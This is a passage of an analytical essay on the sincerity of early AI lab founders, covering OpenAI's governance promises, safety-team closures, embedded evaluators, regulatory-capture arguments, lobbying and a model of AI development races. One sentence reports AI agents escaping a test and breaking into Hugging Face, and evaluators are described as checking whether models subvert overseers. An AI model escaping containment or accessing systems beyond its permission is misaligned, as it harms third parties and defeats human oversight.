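"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. So people who took the large risks seriously chose to write about small ones, much as the founders did in public. Amodei joined OpenAI within weeks, and his co-author Paul Christiano followed in early 2017.

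That June, safety researchers from the two laboratories published a method together. Christiano was the lead author, and Legg and Amodei were among the co-authors. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the first trained on those predictions. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI's researchers were sharing results with DeepMind's shortly before Musk and his co-founders spent the summer discussing how to stop Hassabis from ruling the world.

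The method later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT, so work that began as safety research also made a great deal of money. Ren and colleagues' narrower meaning of safety-washing is relevant because a company can present almost any improvement in obedience as progress on safety. But in 2017 nobody knew the method would help sell a chatbot, so the later profits are poor evidence of the authors' motives.

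Both laboratories spent far more on making AI capable than on making it safe, and a few safety papers would have been an easy way to look responsible. The people they hired are stronger evidence that the effort was serious. Amodei and Christiano had strong views about safety and could embarrass an employer by leaving, as Amodei did when he founded Anthropic. A company that only wanted to look concerned about safety would have had good reason to hire someone more agreeable.

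### OpenAI's non-profit form and its Charter

OpenAI's non-profit status was a promise about who would benefit from AI, but by the summer of 2017, once the promise had become expensive to keep, the founders were privately discussing a for-profit company. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) describes how OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2019 whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, so it could have taken $100 billion before the non-profit received any surplus from that investment.

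The non-profit's board could still fire the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. After pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, he returned within five days and most of the directors who had fired him left. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of a new public benefit corporation, while Microsoft held 27%. The Foundation keeps special governance rights, but Murray and Andhov think it controls the company only "in form".

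In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI made a more unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The clause resembles what Brockman had emailed less than three months earlier under the heading "Moral high ground", so it probably had the same mixture of motives.

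OpenAI would have to give up almost everything it has to keep the promise, which it has never invoked. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as safety-conscious and how likely they are to succeed, so it could always say the conditions hadn't been met. That makes the promise hard to break or enforce. It would be much harder to keep once OpenAI had public shareholders, and Murray and Andhov wrote in May 2026 that the company was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

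### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

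The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's supply later grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the total. The team also lasted only ten of the planned 48 months. If OpenAI supplied the computing power at an even rate, the team received about a fifth of its allotment, or 4% of the mid-2023 supply. Other groups at OpenAI kept working on alignment and might have used some of the rest. But OpenAI had announced the figure to show how seriously it took the problem, and within a year the head of the team said publicly that it was short of computing power. This looks more like safety-washing than anything OpenAI did before 2018.

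The employees who worried most about safety had begun to lose confidence before then. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the attempt to remove Altman. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published.

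OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, it also split up that team in July 2026 and gave senior staff in other teams separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI told Engadget that it had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

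Safety work can continue after a company closes the team responsible for it. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company defined as a critical threshold. It did so despite the commercial disadvantage of a delay with competitors close behind, and only weeks after breaking up the group whose job was to call for such caution.

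### Dismissals and outside assessors in 2026

OpenAI made its most recent promise after its AI agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside OpenAI.

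Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

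OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the firings were fair. Whatever the reason for them, the firings may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, as the researchers said they feared.

The assessors arrived at OpenAI in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the people overseeing them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

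The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The assessors still have far less access than an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it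 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Eight weeks earlier, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Apollo's two planned reports in four months would meet the recommendation on reports, but a six-week visit isn't continuous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. His assessment is fair. OpenAI is giving critics more access than most companies do, and may yet widen it, but the promise had shrunk considerably in nine weeks.

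### Which promises bear on 2014–2017

| Promise | What happened | What it says about 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board at Google, 2014 | It met once, in 2015 | A good deal, especially about Google |
| No military use, 2014, and no weapons, 2018 | Google dropped its public pledge in 2025 | Very little |
| OpenAI as a non-profit, 2015 | Founders discussed a for-profit in 2017 and created one in 2019 | A good deal about 2017, less about 2015 |
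| Stop competing and assist, 2018 | OpenAI has never invoked it | A little, through Brockman's email |
| A fifth of computing power, 2023 | The team closed after ten months | Almost nothing |
| Employee-like access, September 2026 | OpenAI gave narrower access in November | Almost nothing |

In judging a founder's sincerity, how quickly he broke a promise matters more than the fact that he broke it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out 60% confident that a founder was sincere. Over ten years of growing commercial pressure, perhaps 80% of sincere founders and 95% of insincere ones would break a promise that was expensive to keep. Learning that he broke it in that time would lower the reader's confidence only to 56%. If he broke it within a year, which perhaps 10% of sincere founders and 50% of insincere ones would do, their confidence would fall to 23%.

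By that reasoning, Google's failure to convene its ethics board a second time counts much more against Google than its change of policy on weapons. The failure counts less against DeepMind's founders, who spent years trying to get something better, though Hassabis's answer in January 2016 suggests he was not fully candid. OpenAI's founders kept to the non-profit form for about eighteen months before they seriously considered abandoning it. They seem to have meant it at first and given way when they saw how much AGI would cost. By late 2017 they were concealing their doubts from at least one donor.

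OpenAI's later conduct also depended partly on who stayed. Musk, Sutskever, Karpathy, Amodei and Leike had all left by the end of 2024, several of them after disputes about safety or control. Altman and Brockman still led the company when it closed the Superalignment team, so its record is some evidence about them, but it is hardly evidence that the people who left in protest had never been worried.

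The charge of safety-washing is weakest for OpenAI's first year, because one of its founding researchers told an interviewer then that the lab wasn't doing any safety work.

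## Were the warnings a route to regulatory capture?

Unlike a voluntary promise, a safety law also binds a company's competitors, and it may cost them more. Since 2023 some critics have argued that AI companies warned of disaster so that governments would write rules only the richest laboratories could meet. Others argue almost the opposite, that talk of extinction helped the companies escape rules on the harm their products already do. People often call both regulatory capture, but a company with the first plan would lobby for binding rules and a company with the second would lobby against them, so the lobbying record can help tell them apart.

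### How rules can protect an industry

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that a powerful industry would ask the state for rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. He noted that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate the article with the idea. An essay in ProMarket admires the article but objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" overstates how often regulation works this way.

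A rule can protect an industry while looking like a safety measure. In the early 1930s American railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a lower limit for trucks that competed with the railroad, although heavy trucks damage roads whether or not they compete. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more.

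Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such rules win public support. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more on those days. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear extinction and the bootlegger would be a company that expects licensing to keep out its rivals, though a founder could be both.

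Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licence to train the most powerful models costs $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and security. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the licence. If having fewer rivals raised its revenue by 2% at little extra cost, it would gain $200 million and end up about $150 million ahead. A startup with $20 million in revenue couldn't pay for the licence. Neither could volunteers who give their model away, and they might also be unable to promise how others would use it. Exempting small models would help, but a startup would still need the licence once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders. Stigler observed that regulators often slow the growth of new firms as well as their entry.

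Useful rules can also burden small firms more than large ones, so an uneven burden doesn't prove a selfish motive. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug law, which requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Large firms can handle the expense far better than small innovators.

### What Altman's 2015 proposals would have done to OpenAI

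Altman's second blog post of 2015 is the best test of the capture theory for these years because it made specific proposals nine months before OpenAI launched. This table shows how those proposals would have affected a laboratory like OpenAI.

| Altman's proposal | Burden on OpenAI | Benefit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies show regulators what their systems can do | Some work, and less secrecy about progress | Regulators would watch Google too |
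| Offline computers, human approval and outside code review past a certain point | Slower and more expensive research | Little, since Google could afford this more easily |
| The first superhuman machine has almost no effect on the world | OpenAI couldn't sell it | None if OpenAI finished first |
| Research money for groups that comply, especially on safety | None | Potentially large |

The rule for the first superhuman machine is the hardest to explain as self-interest. Under it, a company that won the race would own a machine that could only detect others like it. Altman also cited SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium, as a precedent for classifying private knowledge that could be used to kill large numbers of people. Classification would have been awkward for a laboratory that promised to publish its work.

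The research money would have suited OpenAI well, since it was a non-profit that said it cared about safety. Altman's wish to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" is also suspicious, since a founder would presumably count himself among the good guys. He had told Musk in May that he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, so Google may have been one of the companies he wanted to slow down.

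Altman's and Hassabis's positions on regulation were almost the reverse of what the theory of regulatory capture implies. Stigler described established industries that used the state to keep newcomers out. In early 2015 Altman had no AI laboratory. He invested in startups, and he proposed neither a licence nor a limit on the number of developers. DeepMind was the company with a lead to protect, and Hassabis thought regulation premature.

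Altman wanted to hold back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was running, which slightly supports the suspicion of regulatory capture. A founder who planned to shape the rules in his company's favour would want to speak as the head of a laboratory, but so would one who just wanted people to listen.

### The accusation after ChatGPT

The charge became common in 2023, once OpenAI had a product and a lead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it most directly in a message to Max Tegmark, which the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, LeCun thought, "a small number of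 companies will control AI". His account matches Yandle's coalition almost exactly, with the three company heads as the bootleggers and the three academics as the Baptists.

Andrew Ng, who had joked about overpopulation on Mars, made a similar accusation that October. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had borrowed Yandle's terms that June in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from startups and open-source software. Econlib gives the free-market version of the argument, in which a company that finds constant innovation expensive can instead keep out new firms "by government fiat".

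These critics had interests too. Meta gave away its AI models, Andreessen's firm invested in AI startups, and Ng ran a fund that did the same. They would all have lost money from the licences they warned about. Their prediction about what a strict licence would do to small developers is still reasonable, but the effect of a rule gives little evidence about why Altman or Hassabis had warned of danger eight years earlier.

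Critics concerned about discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms see the opposite danger. Some only wanted the discussion to move to those harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, accuses AI companies of changing the subject on purpose. He contrasts them with tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead drew attention to future dangers, which made present harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He doubts that they agreed on this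 in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked.

Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. A 2016 American government report and a 2021 European Commission document discussed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement from that May, then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

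That sequence fits his theory, but von der Leyen had other reasons to weaken the law, including fear that Europe would fall behind. His evidence also counts against applying the theory to 2014–2017. Musk and Altman had issued their warnings by early 2015. If governments were still ignoring the risk of extinction in 2016 and 2021, those warnings had not displaced anything from the official agenda, so the founders either weren't trying to distract governments or had failed to.

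### Licences in public and rivals in private

The best public evidence for the capture theory is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, which few startups could afford, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

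When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman himself warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that smaller startups and open-source projects should have room to work, though they would still have to comply with some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry testifying beside him, named regulatory capture as another risk. Marcus feared rules that would do nothing but "keep out the little players".

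An exemption for small developers counts in Altman's favour, but it would have done OpenAI little harm, since small developers weren't threatening its lead. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw "benefits and danger", and thought one benefit was that regulators would have fewer companies to watch. That is a real advantage for safety, but a company in that small group would also want legislators to believe it.

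A private email that came out in *Musk v. Altman* shows that Altman had been thinking about how to hold back competitors (reproduced in Willison 2026). On 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a company known for giving its models away, or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

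The first of those aims could be about safety, since it might leave fewer powerful models in circulation. The second looks commercial, and it is the motive that LeCun and Andreessen attributed to Altman, although here he planned to use a free product instead of a law. Stigler thought that companies' own methods of deterring rivals, such as low prices, were much less effective than a government licence. So someone who wanted to hinder new laboratories in October 2022 would probably have noticed by May 2023 that a licence could do the same.

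The email is still weak evidence about the warnings. It doesn't mention danger or regulation, and Altman wrote it more than seven years after his blog posts, when he had investors and a lead over competitors, so at most it shows what he wanted by then.

### What the companies lobbied for

The lobbying record is better evidence than testimony because the companies had to respond to specific legislation. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels to discuss the AI Act. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), the employees were worried that general-purpose AI would be classed as "high-risk". That label would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

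In September OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper arguing that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. It asked them to:

- drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work;
- exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions;
- let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first.

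The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. A month earlier, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, though he soon withdrew the threat.

Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, asking for the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks. These companies are often smaller than those that build general-purpose models, so the change would have moved costs from large firms to small ones, which fits the capture theory. But the small firms were mostly their customers, and lighter duties for general-purpose models would also have helped any new laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI.

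The pattern was similar in California, where a 2024 bill called SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. As Altman had suggested in his testimony, the bill spared small developers and focused on the leading companies. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that Washington should regulate such models because the dangers concerned national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI didn't "criticise a single provision of the bill". Google and Meta opposed it too, according to Obsolete, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk, who by then had his own AI company, supported it, consistent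 with what he had said in 2014.

In his letter, Kwon backed three bills in Congress. By his description, they would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, given researchers more access to computing resources and paid for AI education. He didn't ask Congress for the licensing requirement Altman had suggested fifteen months earlier.

Regulatory capture through licensing benefits a company only once a binding rule exists. A company that wanted it would accept the cost of a rule that hurt its rivals more, and would resist attempts to weaken that rule. A company that wanted to deflect regulation would benefit for as long as no binding rule applied to it. It could safely praise regulation in general, ask for it at a higher level of government or for more powerful future systems, and oppose each bill that came close to passing. OpenAI's conduct in Brussels and Sacramento fits deflection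 much better than capture.

That doesn't show that the warnings were part of the deflection. OpenAI's paper for European officials argued that its products were useful and that it already took precautions. An argument about extinction would hardly have helped it avoid the label "high-risk". In California, Kwon wrote that states could make rules on deepfakes and bias in hiring, but wanted the most catastrophic risks left to the federal government. A company using extinction to distract people from deepfakes would have opposed state rules on deepfakes and accepted them on catastrophic risks. Meta also opposed SB 1047, though it had never warned of extinction, so dislike of regulation seems enough to explain such opposition.

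The preference for light rules has continued. Meyer (2025) reported that legislators who had helped write the AI Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine unreleased models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 Sol model before launch that month but said it didn't expect this to become standard practice.

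Musk favoured government oversight in 2014, but he has since changed his position more than the other leaders. In July 2026 he proposed that leading laboratories give one another a week or two of early access to new models, with the government acting only if a company ignored a security problem. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge what was safe to release. Because established companies would see their rivals' products early, his plan raises a more obvious competition problem than anything in Altman's 2015 posts.

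### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Researchers can directly test one part of the distraction charge, the claim that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

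Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either the catastrophic risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

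Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

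One result in the second study went the other way. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. A few alarming headlines probably don't noticeably reduce concern about present harms.

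The experiments don't measure the effect of years of such headlines, or the effect on legislators. A parliament has limited time, so it may have to choose between risks that a survey respondent can worry about all at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Swoboda and colleagues think executives could well distract from present harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation. But executives can do that without mentioning extinction, and most heads of large technology companies have.

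### The slowdown lawsuit

In September 2026 the accusation took a new form, that AI companies had restricted competition without a regulator's help. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

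The plaintiffs say that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei had seen the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them.

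The alleged agreement would be a strange way to make money. If four leading companies slow down and nobody else has to, their smaller rivals can catch up. The industries Stigler described wanted the state's help partly because a private agreement can't keep newcomers out. Companies that fix prices also tend to do it quietly, whereas these executives announced their views publicly. But an agreement can break antitrust law even if the people who made it were sincerely afraid, so a verdict against the companies wouldn't show that their warnings were a pretext.

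The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dismiss the danger either. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies were allowed to control its safety. His clients accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which is what Altman was asking for in 2015.

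## Did founding a rival laboratory start the AGI race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's founders made it far harder for AI companies to slow down together by creating a competitor to DeepMind in 2015. He is criticizing the effects of their decision, not their motives.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much respect billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and broken a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance in their lives. Those involved included Musk, so Yudkowsky was judging the launch far more important than Musk's work at SpaceX and Tesla.

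Yudkowsky told the story at more length in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Musk had attended a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, presumably the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, and Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally act. He said the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Yudkowsky said Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon and then proposed to put a summoning circle in every household. He thought Musk chose openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite.

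He gave no evidence for that motive, and the founders' emails suggest a different origin. Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015, and Musk had been alarmed about Google and DeepMind since before the 2014 sale. The conference led more directly to an open letter and a grant programme than to OpenAI.

Yudkowsky's argument needs five premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control a machine much more capable than people, and finding out will take a long time.
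2. Developers will take that time only if there are few of them and they trust one another enough to wait.
3. In early 2015 they were starting to build that trust.
4. OpenAI's launch destroyed it.
5. Nobody else would have done similar damage soon afterwards.

If all five claims are true, OpenAI's launch made human extinction considerably more likely. Yudkowsky doesn't state the claim that nobody else would have done the same, but if it is false, OpenAI's founders only did what someone else was about to do.

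There is little evidence of a spirit of cooperation in 2015. Many researchers had signed the open letter, but no laboratory had promised to slow down, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were competing to hire the same people. In an online debate about Yudkowsky's posts, one commenter asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have ruined, and whether it had stopped safety researchers from talking to each other. It hadn't, as researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on learning from human preferences in June 2017.

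The launch did more harm to trust between the people in charge. According to Mallaby, Musk chaired the only meeting of Google's safety board for DeepMind while helping to set up a competitor. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's charge, because the board was a real institution where outsiders could question DeepMind's plans. The board might have failed anyway, since Google later resisted outside control.

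Some people now accuse almost everyone involved of starting the race. In *Speedrun* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention about OpenAI's history, one speaker says that "the exact people" who claimed to be most worried started it, and names Hassabis and Amodei as well as Altman and Musk.

### How a new laboratory could add to the danger

People who defended Yudkowsky in the 2021 debate suggested several ways OpenAI might have done harm. The simplest is that agreement is harder with two leading laboratories than with one. The difficulty grows quickly as more laboratories join, because every pair needs some reason to trust each other, and the number of pairs rises from one with two laboratories to fifteen with six.

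OpenAI also encouraged a belief that AI research belongs to everyone. Alexander objected in 2015 that this would help careless developers. The later worry was that careful developers would feel pressure to publish dangerous results, because a laboratory that withheld them would look selfish to its own staff and other researchers if they expected everyone to publish.

OpenAI's results also attracted competitors. GPT-3, a program it announced in 2020, could write fluently after learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's researchers had described how such programs improved as they grew, so other companies could see both a method and a way to make money.

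One participant in the debate argued that openness reduces the pressure to race, because a laboratory that knows its rivals will publish can pause to think about safety and be only weeks or months behind. He compared this to the arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which relied on each side being able to inspect the other. Another replied that leading laboratories could share information with each other without giving it to the whole world, since publishing brings in new competitors.

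Competition can also make laboratories more secretive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it harder for rival countries to cooperate on safety research and for the public to debate the risks. OpenAI may have done harm by publishing freely in its early years and later by keeping the details of its leading models to itself.

### A model of the race

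*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI existed, sets out a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

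A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

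*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of ½, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses ⅕ and the risk rises to 80%.

More information makes this worse. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a lead of Δ, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, and losing *s*(1 − *e*), so it gives up once *s* falls to Δ/*e*. Two random teams are on average ⅓ apart in capability, and the top two of five are only ⅙ apart. With an enmity of 1, the risk is therefore 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

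This table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1.

| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, no capabilities known | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity ½, no capabilities known | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity ½, all capabilities known | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of ½ and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five.

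The model shows why people disagree so much about OpenAI, though its percentages aren't estimates of the real risk. A lone team has nobody to race, so it takes full precautions. Assuming an enmity of 1 and no information, OpenAI's arrival raised the risk from 0 to 50% if it was the second team. If it was the sixth, after DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, the risk rose only from 80% to 83%.

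OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, so they probably felt strong enmity towards DeepMind. People who fear a dictatorship will accept a lot of danger to prevent one.

### Where the model may fail

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. Yudkowsky denies this. He told Bankless that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, so it doesn't matter who builds one first. In his view, a careful leading team would need years of research before it had any precautions to take, and a race does harm mainly by leaving less time for that research.

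The model also treats all teams as equally aware of the danger, so it can't represent OpenAI's main defence, that a worried laboratory might be safer than the one it overtook. And it doesn't allow for a new team weakening an old one, as OpenAI did when it hired Sutskever from Google.

The race in the model also happens only once, and developers earn nothing before it ends. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model with many rounds, in which developers share the income from intermediate products according to their speed. That is closer to the race since ChatGPT, in which laboratories have needed sales to pay for their next AI systems.

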